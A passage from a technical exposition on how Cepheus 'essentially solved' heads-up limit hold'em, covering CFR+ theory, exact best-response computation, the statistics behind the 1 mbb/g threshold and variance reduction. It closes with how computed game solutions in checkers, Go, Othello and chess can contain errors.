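The original proof also contained a mistake. Its argument linking regret to exploitability assumes that both players update at the same time, but in CFR+ they take turns. Gabriele Farina and colleagues found a sequence of strategies in which both players have zero regret when they take turns, yet a best response still gains half a point per game against the average strategies. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018) repaired the proof in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*. They showed that taking turns adds a term to the exploitability bound.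 This term depends on how much each update improves the first player's result against the opponent's current strategy. In CFR+ an update never makes this result worse, so the extra term cannot raise the original bound, which still holds.

### The group kept the last strategy

Even a tight version of the theorem would not have applied to Cepheus, because the theorem concerns the average of all the strategies and the group kept only the last one. In their tests on Rhode Island hold'em, the current CFR+ strategy approached equilibrium faster than the average strategy from CFR. In full hold'em, they measured both and found the average more exploitable, so they discarded it.

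The last strategy does not always improve like this. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) tested the CFR+ update rule on a game with three actions for each player and a single equilibrium. The players took turns updating their strategies, as in CFR+. After 100,000 iterations, the amounts each player could gain by switching to a best response still added up to about 0.1. The individual strategies kept moving around the equilibrium without settling on it.

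Later theory has not closed this gap for the algorithm that Cepheus used. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) cite only a guarantee for the average strategy when players using this update rule take turns updating. The error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. They proved that the last strategy converges for two modified rules, in games written as a table of payoffs. One of these rules also uses the most recent regrets to forecast the next round, but gives them only half their usual weight.

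For Cepheus, the group had to compute a best response to the final strategy, which put its exploitability at 0.986 mbb/g.

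## Measuring Cepheus against its worst possible opponent

The theory behind CFR+ gives no useful bound on how much Cepheus can lose, so the guarantee comes from computing an exact best response to the finished strategy.

### A best response in a three-card game

A cut-down version of Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can check or bet another chip. After a check, the player with the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or call, and the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other.

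Suppose the first player always bets with a king, always checks with a queen, and bets with a jack half the time. The second player's best response to a bet depends on how likely the first player was to bet with each card. These reach probabilities are 1 for a king, 0 for a queen and ½ for a jack. For each card they might hold, the second player adds up the possible results of calling, weighted by the reach probabilities, and then does the same for folding.

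| Second player's card | First player's possible cards | Calling | Folding | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | king (1), queen (0) | −2 | −1 | fold |
| Queen | king (1), jack (½) | −2 + 1 = −1 | −1 − ½ = −1½ | call |
| King | queen (0), jack (½) | +1 | −½ | call |

An opponent who holds a queen and could see the first player's card would call against a jack and fold against a king, for a total of 0. The real opponent can't see the card and must choose the same action in both cases, and the better choice is to call, for a total of −1.

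The second player's best actions after a bet give a total of −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. After a check the second player has no decision, and the same weighting gives −1 with a jack, +½ with a queen and +1½ with a king, for a total of +1. The two totals cancel, so the best response breaks even. A perfect first player would win an average of 1/18 of a chip per game, so this strategy has an exploitability of 1/18.

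In a longer game, the calculation repeats this choice at each of the responding player's information sets. It adds up the values of the branches wherever the other player moves or a card is dealt.

### Making the calculation fast enough

Researchers long thought that finding a strategy's worst possible opponent in limit hold'em was infeasible. Johanson and colleagues counted 9.17 × 10^17 game states, about three times the figure in the later paper on Cepheus. Visiting each state once would take ten years even at three billion states per second. They found four ways to shorten the computation.

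The first uses the fact that the reach probabilities after a bet in the three-card game are the same whichever card the second player holds. In hold'em a player can have any of up to 1,326 hands, and the conventional method looks up the opponent's strategy again for each one. The faster program goes through a much smaller tree containing only the public events (bets and face-up cards). It passes down a list of reach probabilities for all the opponent's hands and returns a list of values for all the responder's hands. Strategies can fill many gigabytes, so looking them up is slow, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

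The second saving comes at the showdown, when the players compare hands. With five public cards on the table, each player could have any of 1,081 hands, which makes more than a million pairs. The program sorts the hands by strength instead of comparing every pair. To value a hand, it needs only the total probability of the opponent's weaker, equal and stronger hands, and it can update these totals as it moves up the list rather than recalculate them.

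These totals include some impossible hands, because two players cannot hold the same card. The program subtracts the opponent's hands that contain the responder's first card, then those that contain the second. This subtracts the hand containing both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The program gets exactly the same values as before, 7.7 times faster.

The third saving combines deals that differ only in the names of the suits into one deal and multiplies its value by the number of deals it represents. This makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller, but it is valid only if the strategy being tested doesn't depend on suit names either. If the three savings multiply, the combined saving is a factor of about 18,000.

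The work divides into independent parts after the first betting round. Seven betting sequences lead to the second round, and each can combine with any of the 1,755 sets of public cards, which makes 12,285 parts for each seat and 24,570 in total. Each part takes about four and a half minutes, so one processor would need 76 days to finish them all, and 72 processors can finish in just over a day.

Timbers and colleagues call calculating a strategy's worst possible opponent "(barely) feasible" for limit hold'em. The calculation is much easier for smaller games, and takes under two minutes for the benchmark games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Games larger than limit hold'em need approximate methods.

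### What 0.986 mbb/g measures

Bowling and colleagues used this technique on Cepheus's final strategy and found that a best response wins 0.986 mbb/g, averaged over the two seats. With a $10 big blind, that is about one cent per game. The result is just below the 1 mbb/g threshold they had set for calling the game essentially solved.

The calculation covers every deal and every sequence of bets, rather than a sample of hands, and weights each by its probability. The resulting expected loss is therefore exact apart from tiny rounding errors.

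Cepheus's exploitability is too small to have been measured by playing games. Bowling and colleagues note that a match of 100,000 ordinary games has a margin of error of about 31 mbb/g. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to 0.1 mbb/g would take nearly ten billion games.

### Bounds on the dealer's advantage

One seat in heads-up hold'em is better than the other. A program that always folds loses half a big blind as the dealer and can lose a whole one in the other seat, so its exploitability is the average, 750 mbb/g. Cepheus has a strategy for each seat, and each strategy needs its own best-response calculation.

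- As the dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average against any opponent. The game is therefore worth at least that much to the dealer.
- In the other seat, Cepheus loses at most 89.7 mbb/g on average to any dealer. The game therefore cannot be worth more than that to the dealer.

Poker players had long believed that the dealer has the advantage, and the first bound proves it.

The three-card game has bounds of the same kind. The first player's strategy above guarantees at least 0 on average. If the second player always calls with a king, always folds a jack and calls half the time with a queen, the first player can win at most 1/12 of a chip per hand on average. The game's value to the first player must therefore lie between 0 and 1/12, and it is in fact 1/18.

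If v is the dealer's game value in hold'em, Cepheus falls short of perfect play by v − 87.7 as the dealer and by 89.7 − v in the other seat. Adding the two shortfalls cancels v:

(v − 87.7) + (89.7 − v) = 2.0

Exploitability is the average over the two seats, so it is half of this gap. With unrounded figures, exploitability is 0.986 mbb/g and the gap is 1.972 mbb/g.

Because v is not known exactly, nobody knows how the 1.972 divides between the seats, and nearly all of it could come from one. The 0.986 applies to an opponent who alternates seats, as players normally do. An opponent who always took the same seat might gain almost twice as much, relative to the game value.

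### What matches against Cepheus miss

Bowling and colleagues also played Cepheus against the Alberta group's older programs. They used each deal twice, with the players switching seats, to reduce the effect of luck. Most of the matches covered a million deals. The figures below are in mbb/g.

| Program | Year | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | too slow to compute | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
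| Hyperborean 2007 | 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

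Cepheus won only 19 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2009, about 4% of what a best response would win. Bowling and colleagues attribute that version's better play and higher exploitability to strategy grafting, which solves a simplified game in separate pieces and joins the results. Working in pieces lets the program distinguish more finely between hands, which helps in ordinary play but doesn't guarantee that the joined strategy is hard to exploit.

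The three-card game shows how a near-perfect opponent can miss a large weakness. A perfect second player calls with a queen a third of the time. Against that player, a first player who bluffs half the time with a jack still wins 1/18 of a chip per game, exactly as much as a perfect first player would, so a match between them would never reveal the excessive bluffing. The second player could profit from it only by calling more often with a queen. Calling every time with a queen would be the best response, but it would lose 1/6 of a chip per game to a first player who stopped bluffing. Cepheus plays close to an equilibrium and does not adapt to its opponents, so it misses this kind of profit.

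CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 group hands in the same way, but the researchers computed CFR-BR's strategy against an opponent that treats every hand separately and responds as well as possible. This method leads to the least exploitable strategy that the grouping allows, and it cut exploitability from 106 to 37 mbb/g. CFR-BR lost slightly more to Cepheus than Hyperborean 2011 did, but the difference is well within the margins of error, so the matches don't establish which of the two plays better against it.

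*Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) gives a clearer case, in which the same two methods compete on two coarser groupings. Ordinary CFR produced strategies exploitable for 305 and 289 mbb/g, while those from CFR-BR were exploitable for about 93 and 61. But the CFR-BR strategies lost to the ordinary ones by 17 to 26 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 1.2. An ordinary CFR strategy is close to an equilibrium of the simplified game, so no opponent limited to the same groups can gain much against it. CFR-BR does worse against such opponents in order to lose less to opponents without that limit.

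Two programs can also differ more in match results than in exploitability. In the 2010 competition, GS6 lost to Rockhopper by 37 mbb/g, but a best response wins only 18 mbb/g more from GS6 than from Rockhopper (318 versus 300).

### How the measurements changed the group's plans

Before 2011, researchers could see newer poker programs beating older ones but could not tell whether the programs were getting closer to an equilibrium. The exact calculations showed that they generally were. For every method of grouping hands that Johanson and colleagues tested, using more groups made the strategy less exploitable.

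The calculations also showed that running CFR for longer on a simplified game can make a strategy more exploitable in the real one. In one of Johanson's tests, exploitability in real hold'em fell to 277 mbb/g and then rose to 305, while the strategy kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a program gets better on its training data and worse on other data.

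CFR-BR avoids that problem, and the group hoped it might be enough to solve the game. In 2012 they ran it on a version of hold'em that grouped hands only in the last betting round. They used about two terabytes of memory and 1,024 processor cores, and exploitability was still 26.6 mbb/g when they stopped. Johanson writes that the trend suggested exploitability would reach 1 mbb/g only when the simplified game was as large as the real one, so the group turned to the full game.

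### Games against people

Polaris, one of the older programs in the table, beat a team of professionals in 2008, winning three matches, losing two and tying one. Each match had 500 deals, played twice. Judged by money won, none of the six results was statistically significant. Johanson later reanalysed five of the matches with a method that uses Polaris's known strategy to remove much of the luck. In this analysis, Polaris came out ahead in four matches, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

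Polaris switched between five strategies during these matches, and a best response to each would win between 227 and 264 mbb/g. Johanson calls the program "shockingly exploitable by human standards". The professionals could have beaten it comfortably with only a fraction of those winnings, but they had no access to its strategies and only a few thousand hands to find its weaknesses.

Cepheus has played many more games against people, mostly of unknown ability. In January 2015 the group put it on a public website, where visitors could choose a username and play matches of 100 games. Over about two years, 39,564 usernames played 3.56 million games, and Cepheus won 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g.

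This average is weak evidence of how Cepheus would do against strong players. Only 7,878 of the usernames finished a match, and visitors completed about a fifth of the matches they started. They may also have kept playing while ahead and quit while losing, which would distort their results.

Ranking the visitors by their winnings would have put many lucky players at the top, so Bowling and colleagues first removed everyone with fewer than 500 games. The remaining 821 usernames, about 2% of the total, had played half of all the games. The researchers split each username's games into two sets, with equal numbers from each seat. They used the first set to rank the players in five equal tiers and the second to measure how much each tier lost. Luck in the first set could still put a player in the wrong tier, but it could not improve that tier's measured result.

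The players lost 225, 195, 119, 106 and 87 mbb/g, from the weakest tier to the strongest. Even the top tier lost more on average than any of the older programs, although the margin of error for PsOpti4 is wide enough to include 87. The top tier also lost more than the 50 mbb/g that a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent. But the top fifth of regular visitors to a free website are not necessarily experts, so these results do not show how much the best professionals would lose.

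They also do not show the most that a program could win from such players. On an earlier play-money site, Polaris 2008 won 120 ± 14 mbb/g from its human opponents. The group then used a million recorded games to build a program aimed at the typical mistakes of people on that site. It won 341 ± 59 mbb/g, even though it distinguished between hands much less finely than Polaris did. Johanson cautions that this was not a controlled experiment, since the two programs may have faced different players.

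## What "essentially solved" certifies

A best response wins 0.986 mbb/g from Cepheus, so Cepheus's strategy is not an exact solution. Bowling and colleagues still call the game "essentially solved", meaning that a lifetime of play cannot distinguish the strategy from an exact solution at 95% confidence.

### Deriving the threshold

To turn this definition into a number, Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who always plays the best response. That comes to

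200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

The result of a single hand depends mostly on luck, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 5 big blinds. Over n hands, the expected winnings grow in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to about 5√n big blinds because good and bad luck partly cancel. A small advantage therefore becomes visible over enough hands.

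The total over millions of hands follows a normal distribution, and one time in 20 such a total falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value. The threshold is the exploitability at which a shortfall of that size would leave the opponent exactly even:

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand, or 1.05 mbb/g

Bowling and colleagues round this to 1 mbb/g. They take the standard deviation from Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (2008). The standard deviation varies with the players' styles, and it ranged from 4.2 to 6.0 big blinds in the matches between Polaris and professionals that Johanson reanalysed. If it were below 4.7 for Cepheus against a best response, the threshold would drop below 0.986 and Cepheus would fail to meet it. Their figure is reasonable, because the margin of error they report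 for Cepheus's games against website visitors corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.0.

### Seventy years against Cepheus

The table applies these numbers to Cepheus. Its entries are calculated from the published figures, with amounts in big blinds. The last column gives the chance that the opponent wins enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that Cepheus is perfect.

| Time played | Expected winnings | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead | Chance of a significant result |
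|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2.4 | 245 | 50.4% | 5.1% |
| One year | 864 | 4,680 | 57% | 7% |
| Ten years | 8,640 | 14,800 | 72% | 14% |
| 70 years | 60,500 | 39,200 | 94% | 46% |

A perfect opponent would therefore probably make a profit. With a $10 big blind, the expected winnings over 70 years are about $605,000, or only two dollars an hour.

Over a lifetime of play, the opponent would also have a 46% chance of finding statistically significant evidence that Cepheus is imperfect. Against an exact solution, the same test would give a false alarm in 5% of lifetimes.

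In the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling says of such opponents that "they still cannot be certain they are actually winning". That is correct if it means that, before starting, they cannot be 95% sure of finishing ahead, since their chance is 94%. But they could still prove their advantage from the results.

A stricter definition could require the flaw to be hard to detect. If the definition allowed a perfect opponent only a 10% chance of a statistically significant result in a lifetime of play, the threshold would be 0.23 mbb/g. Cepheus's exploitability is more than four times that.

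Requiring the opponent to reach 99% confidence instead of 95% raises the threshold to 1.49 mbb/g, because the opponent needs stronger evidence and a weaker program can go undetected.

### Faster opponents and shorter careers

The label "essentially solved" depends on human speed. A program playing 1,000 hands a second would get through 61.3 million hands in about 17 hours. A thousand people pooling their results could do it in 26 days at the pace Bowling and colleagues assume. In Spice (2015), *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning*, the poker researcher Tuomas Sandholm includes this condition when he says that nobody can beat Cepheus with statistical significance in a lifetime "at the pace a human plays poker". His claim is still slightly too strong, given the 46% chance.

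The assumptions are demanding for real people. Someone playing 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years would complete 16 million hands, which raises the threshold to 2.05 mbb/g. The 3.56 million games that visitors played on Cepheus's website are only 6% of the hands in the imagined lifetime. No person could memorise a best response to Cepheus, let alone play it without a mistake.

### Taking luck out of the results

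The threshold also assumes that the opponent judges the match by money won. Other methods remove much of the luck and need far fewer hands.

In duplicate poker, two partners play the same cards from opposite seats at separate tables. Johanson found that averaging the partners' results cuts the standard deviation from about 5 big blinds to 1.8. Two perfect opponents playing Cepheus this way would have a 95% chance of being ahead after about ten years.

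Johanson's analysis of the Polaris matches went further by combining two methods. The first, DIVAT, estimates how much the cards favoured each player and corrects for it. The second, imaginary observations, averages over all the hands Polaris might have held, weighted by how likely Polaris was to play each one that way. This works because the human could not see Polaris's cards and so would have acted the same whatever they were. Together the methods cut the standard deviation at a single table to roughly 1 big blind.

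In the 2007 contest, Polaris won one match against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, tied one and lost two, but none of the results was statistically significant. After the corrections, Polaris came out ahead in all four matches, three of them significantly. If the corrections worked as well for an opponent of Cepheus, the threshold would fall to about 0.21 mbb/g, and a perfect opponent would need a little over three years instead of 79 for a 95% chance of a positive corrected result.

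*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), a later method, also corrects for the players' random choices. For each card dealt and each random choice by a player whose strategy the analyst knows, it adds the expected value before the event and subtracts the value after it. The correction is therefore negative for lucky events and positive for unlucky ones.

The bluffing game used earlier to explain randomisation shows how these corrections work. The bettor bluffs with a third of the jacks, and the caller calls two thirds of the time. The game is worth 1/3 to the bettor, who on average wins 5/3 with a king and loses 1 with a jack.

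| What happened | Bettor's result | Correction for the card | Correction for the caller's choice | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, called | 2 | −4/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| King, caller folds | 1 | −4/3 | +2/3 | 1/3 |
| Jack, checked | −1 | +4/3 | none | 1/3 |
| Jack, bluff called | −2 | +4/3 | +1 | 1/3 |
| Jack, caller folds to bluff | 1 | +4/3 | −2 | 1/3 |

(The choice between bluffing and checking needs no correction here, because both are worth −1 with a jack.)

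The results range from −2 to 2, but the corrected result is always 1/3, so a single hand is enough to find the value of the game. In practice the analyst has only estimates of the values. Burch and colleagues proved that the corrections average zero even if the estimates are wrong, so bad estimates leave more noise but don't favour either player.

They tested AIVAT, combined with imaginary observations, on two kinds of poker. In Leduc poker, with nearly exact values, it cut the standard deviation by 99.8% even when the analyst knew only one player's strategy. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, with rough values, the reduction was 68%, enough to reach the same conclusion with a tenth of the hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists evaluations of Pluribus and DeepStack, another poker program, among the main applications of these methods.

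An opponent must know Cepheus's whole strategy to play the best response to it. That knowledge is enough to calculate the exploitability directly, as the Alberta group did, without playing a hand. The lifetime test therefore involves an opponent who uses complete knowledge of the program to choose every move but ignores it when judging the results.

### Noisier games get looser thresholds

The threshold is proportional to the standard deviation, so the same loss can pass in one game and fail in another. The table shows the threshold for 61.3 million hands under different conditions. Every row after the first is calculated by applying Bowling and colleagues' formula to another case.

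| Game and method of judging results | Standard deviation (big blinds) | Threshold (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em, money won | 5 | 1.05 |
| Limit hold'em, duplicate with two partners | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| No-limit hold'em, money won | 13 | 2.7 |
| No-limit hold'em, AIVAT | 4 | 0.85 |
| Limit hold'em plus a coin toss for 200 big blinds | 200 | 42 |
| No chance and no random choices | 0 | 0 |

The no-limit figures are for players who start each hand with 100 big blinds. A program could lose more than twice as much as Cepheus in that game, and the game would still count as essentially solved.

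In an artificial case, the players also bet 200 big blinds on a fair coin toss before every hand. The toss does not change how anyone should play poker or how exploitable any strategy is. But the added luck would raise the threshold for "essentially solved" above 37 mbb/g, the amount that CFR-BR, the Alberta group's 2012 program, loses to a best response. The game would then have counted as essentially solved without any improvement in the program.

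Checkers is at the other extreme. If a program plays checkers without randomising, one loss proves that it has not solved the game. No random variation can obscure a mistake, so only an exact solution can pass the test.

### The bound and the label

Bowling and colleagues support two claims. The first is an upper bound of 0.986 mbb/g on Cepheus's expected loss when the players alternate seats. This bound does not depend on lifespans or confidence levels, and it holds against human and computer opponents over any number of hands. An opponent cannot beat it by learning during the match, because Cepheus uses the same strategy for every hand.

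The bound limits the average loss per hand, not the total loss or the result of any one session. Over a trillion hands, a best response would win about 986 million big blinds, and luck would barely affect the result. Over 100 hands, however, the standard deviation is 50 big blinds, so Cepheus can easily lose to a beginner.

The second claim is the label "essentially solved", which depends on comparing the bound with the amount of luck in the game and the number of hands a person can play. *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em* describes essentially solving a game as finding an approximate equilibrium and arguing that the approximation is good enough given the game's randomness. A different human lifespan or playing speed would change that argument but not the equilibrium.

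The comparison is still useful for judging the size of the bound. This table shows roughly how long a best response, playing 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day, would need to have a 95% chance of being ahead of each program. The times are calculated from the published exploitabilities, using a standard deviation of 5 big blinds throughout.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Hands needed | Time needed |
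|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 350 | under 2 hours |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 3,700 | 1.5 days |
| CFR-BR | 37 | 49,000 | 20 days |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 69 million | 79 years |

The number of hands needed to show, at a given level of confidence, that a best response beats a strategy grows with the inverse square of the strategy's exploitability. CFR-BR is 38 times as exploitable as Cepheus, so showing this for Cepheus takes about 1,400 times as many hands.

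### Criticism and defence of the label

Press reports often treated "essentially solved" as a promise that Cepheus would win. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a computer program took the gambling out of poker* told readers considering an evening against Cepheus that "you're guaranteed to lose". But over an evening of 800 hands, a player who loses 170 mbb/g on average, as Cepheus's website visitors did, would still finish ahead by luck about one time in six. For the strongest fifth of regular visitors, who lost 87 mbb/g, the chance is about 31%.

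Academic writers have overstated the result too. Newall (2018), in a published commentary, writes that Cepheus "cannot be beaten, even in a human lifetime of play". By the calculation above, a perfect opponent would finish ahead in 94% of lifetimes. In his thesis, Johanson describes solving a game as reaching the point where a program "will never lose again", but then gives the exploitability and the narrower statement about 95% confidence.

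In *A type of poker "solved"*, a forum thread started by the user EdLee, one contributor said that people could "quibble" over how solved the game was, since a best response still wins about 0.05 big bets per 100 hands (0.986 mbb/g, with a big bet equal to two big blinds). The same contributor accepted that the strategy was very close to an equilibrium. Another objected to a news report that the computer had to break even or win in the long run, arguing that nobody could say this in theory. An exact equilibrium strategy does guarantee it for a player who alternates seats, so the report was wrong about Cepheus only because its strategy is approximate.

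A former member of the Alberta group also stressed in a blog post, *UofA CPRG Solves Heads-Up Fixed Limit Hold'em*, that the solution is approximate and exploitable. The post mistakenly gives the limit on the solution's exploitability as one thousandth of a blind per 100 hands instead of per hand.

The Alberta group acknowledged the remaining error. Bowling told the Press Herald, "We're not quite perfect". Burch defended the label in Card Player's *How Supercomputers Will Transform The Way We Learn Poker*, saying that a lifetime is too short for someone to be "likely" to notice the difference from an exact solution. His wording fits the calculation, since 46% is just below an even chance. He also pointed out that earlier programs had no comparable limit on what a perfect opponent could win. This second argument is stronger because it relies on the bound and does not depend on how long people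 live.

The same article includes a different objection from people who care more about winning money. Tim Reiff, a former professional who builds poker programs, said that human players should concentrate on exploiting their opponents' mistakes, which Cepheus does not try to do. The professional David Sklansky made a similar point about winning more from beginners. Neither the bound nor the label means that Cepheus wins as much as possible from weak players.

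A program that never adapts is useful for some purposes. *Diametrically opposed sex-specific effects of autistic traits on risk-taking in poker* (2026) used Cepheus as the opponent so that every participant would face the same strategy.

### Individual moves

The certificate covers Cepheus's strategy as a whole and does not establish that each move is correct. As dealer, Cepheus opens by calling instead of raising or folding in 0.06% of hands. Newall quotes Burch as saying that such rare moves are "most likely part of the noise" left by the approximation. If each of these calls were a mistake that cost a whole big blind, they would add only 0.6 mbb to the average loss per hand as dealer, and the bound is too loose to rule out a loss that small.

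The quality of Cepheus's play is even less certain in situations that it avoids. Bad play after a move that Cepheus never makes would not affect its exploitability, because no opponent would ever encounter it. People who wanted to learn from Cepheus could use the website to look up what it would do at any point in a hand. If they have already made a move that Cepheus would almost never make, the bound gives them little assurance about its advice for the rest of the hand.

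### Fees and playing software

Bowling and colleagues solved a zero-sum game, but casinos and poker sites usually take a fee, called the rake, so the two players lose money between them. One contributor to the forum thread puts the usual fee in American casinos at about 3% of the pot. On a pot of only four big blinds, that is 0.12 big blinds, more than 100 times what a perfect opponent wins from Cepheus in an average hand. After the fee, that opponent would almost certainly lose money, and two exact equilibrium players certainly would.

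A fixed hourly charge does not affect how the players should play, because they pay the same amount whatever they do, but a fee taken as a percentage of the pot does. Folding before the pot grows avoids some of that fee, so a hand that was barely worth playing without it may no longer be. Cepheus's strategy was not designed for a game with a percentage fee and may not be close to an equilibrium in it. The original bound still limits what Cepheus loses to the other player, but Cepheus also pays its share of the fee. Another contributor to the thread suggested rerunning the algorithm with a fee to see how much the strategy changes.

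The certificate also applies to the probabilities in the strategy, not to the software that plays it. A program could have a perfect strategy and still lose heavily if it revealed its cards, looked up the probabilities for the wrong situation or chose its moves with predictable random numbers.

In the bluffing game, predictable random numbers can wipe out the bettor's average winnings. The bettor still bluffs with a third of the jacks, but the caller can now predict in which games the bettor would bluff if dealt a jack. In those games the bettor bets with either card, so the caller always calls, and the bettor wins 2 with a king and loses 2 with a jack. In the other games the bettor bets only with a king, so the caller folds to every bet, and the bettor wins 1 with a king and loses 1 with a jack. The bettor now averages 0 instead of 1/3, no better than a player who never bluffs, although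 the strategy's probabilities are still exactly right.

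## How a computed solution could be wrong

A mistake in the computation behind a certificate may make the guarantee itself false. This is more serious than bad random numbers, which spoil the play of a correct strategy. Nobody can read through a proof with 10^14 positions, so people who solve games rely on several safeguards, each suited to a different kind of error.

### Human solutions that computers overturned

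Experts made such mistakes long before computers did. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, a checkers journal published a position in 1800 and claimed that White wins it. Players argued about the claim until a paper in 1900 convinced them it was right, and they named the position the "100-year position". In 1997 the grandmaster Don Lafferty asked Jonathan Schaeffer to confirm the win. Schaeffer's program Chinook found a draw in a split second. Lafferty then saw that the accepted proof went wrong on its third move, an error that dozens of experts had missed.

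In 2009, van der Werf and Winands corrected the published human values for four small Go boards:

| Board | Black's margin, human analysis | Black's margin, MIGOS II | What the analysts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 5 | 21 | a win that the solver found only at 39 plies |
| 4×6 | 1 | 8 | Black's move at b1, the fifth of the game |
| 4×7 | 4 | 28 | a similar move, the seventh of the game |
| 5×6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | the seventh move, without which the correct fifth looks bad |

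All four errors underestimated Black. Ted Drange, who had published values for these boards, went through the games with van der Werf by email, and they identified the mistakes. (The 4×7 value holds only under MIGOS II's rules.)

### Two positions with the same key

MIGOS II may use the wrong stored result if two different positions share a numerical key. A search of M positions contains about M²/2 pairs, and with N possible keys each pair has a 1/N chance of sharing one. The chance of at least one collision is therefore about M²/2N, provided that this number is small. For 5 × 10^11 positions and keys of effectively 88 bits, it is

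(5 × 10^11)² / (2 × 2^88) ≈ 4 × 10^-4

or one in 2,500. With 64-bit keys, the same formula would predict about 6,800 collisions.

The estimate is probably too high. It counts every pair of positions in the search, but a new position can be confused only with one still in the table, which had room for only about 67 million positions at a time on the standard machine.

As an extra precaution, MIGOS II tested whether each move it read from the table was legal. Frequent collisions would have produced some illegal moves, and van der Werf and Winands saw none. A single collision could still have gone undetected if the stored move was legal.

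### Faults in the hardware

While building the checkers databases, Schaeffer and colleagues had to deal with a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash and network errors. They gave every 1,024 bytes a checksum, which is a short number calculated from the data that almost always changes if the data change. They also compared checksums after copying a file over the network, and a copy failed at least once a month. The checksums exposed a subtle bug in the program as well.

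For Othello, Takizawa used computers with error-correcting memory, which can detect and repair small errors in stored data. This memory does not help if the processor miscalculates, and Takizawa accepts that nobody can entirely rule out such faults. He ran many of the searches on a single core, where the program examines the same positions every time, so anyone can rerun a search and check that the number of positions matches.

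### A consistent table can still be wrong

A checksum cannot detect an error if the program wrote the wrong value in the first place. The checkers group therefore used about 40% of the running time to check that the value of each stored position followed from the values of the positions one move later.

In October 2001, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice computed their own databases for up to eight pieces. When they and the Alberta group compared results, some values for seven-piece positions differed. A few thousand of the Alberta group's values were wrong, although the tables had passed all the group's tests.

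Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain the cause, but a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose the only move from position A leads to B, and the only move from B leads back to A. Neither player ever wins, so both positions are draws. A table that lists A as a win and B as a loss for the player to move would still pass the check, because the move from A leads to a position listed as lost for the opponent, and the only move from B leads to one listed as won for the opponent.

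The check would catch this error if the table also recorded the number of moves to the end of the game. That number has to fall with every move of a winning line, which is impossible in a loop. Trice and Dodgen describe such a table in *The 7-Piece Perfect Play Lookup Database for the Game of Checkers*, but the Alberta group's tables lack these distances. Connect Four and Othello cannot have this problem, because every move adds a disc and so no position can recur.

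### How far one error travels

When the checkers group announced their result in 2007, they argued that an undetected error would probably not change it. A wrong value for a position 40 plies from the start would affect the result only if the error carried all the way back to the opening, which they considered extremely unlikely. Takizawa says much the same about Othello.

Whether a single error changes the result depends on how often Black has another move that also draws. As a rough calculation, suppose the proof lists a position as a draw for Black when it is really a loss. Black makes 20 of the 40 moves leading to it, and another move at any of those points might also have drawn. The error changes the result only if none of the 20 points offers such a move. If each point has an independent 50% chance of offering one, the probability of this is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If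 the chance at each point is only 10%, the probability is about 12%. Alternatives are scarcer in checkers than in most games because captures are forced.

Even when the argument works, it supports only the value of the game, which for checkers would still be a draw. The strategy would be exploitable, because the program still follows the moves in its proof and an opponent who knows about the error can steer it into the lost position every time.

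The argument is also much weaker against bugs. A memory fault may spoil one position, while a bug can spoil every position with a certain feature. The forward search in checkers covered some 10^14 positions, so a bug affecting one in ten million would cause ten million errors. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result, about ten would do so on average. The errors would also be correlated, since the same bug could affect the alternative moves that might have saved Black.

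Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* describes an error in a program for building chess endgame tables. The program failed to record checkmates in endings where the longest win takes one move. The mistake spread to seven tables with four pieces, 35 with five and many with six before a user spotted it.

### Checking the programs

Checking a solution with a second program won't catch a bug that both programs share. Nalimov's widely used chess tables have a separate verification program, but Hurd and Haworth report that it shares 80% of its code with the program that generates the tables. A program can also misread a correct table. The checkers program KingsRow lost a game it could have drawn at a computer world championship because of a bug in the code that read its tables.

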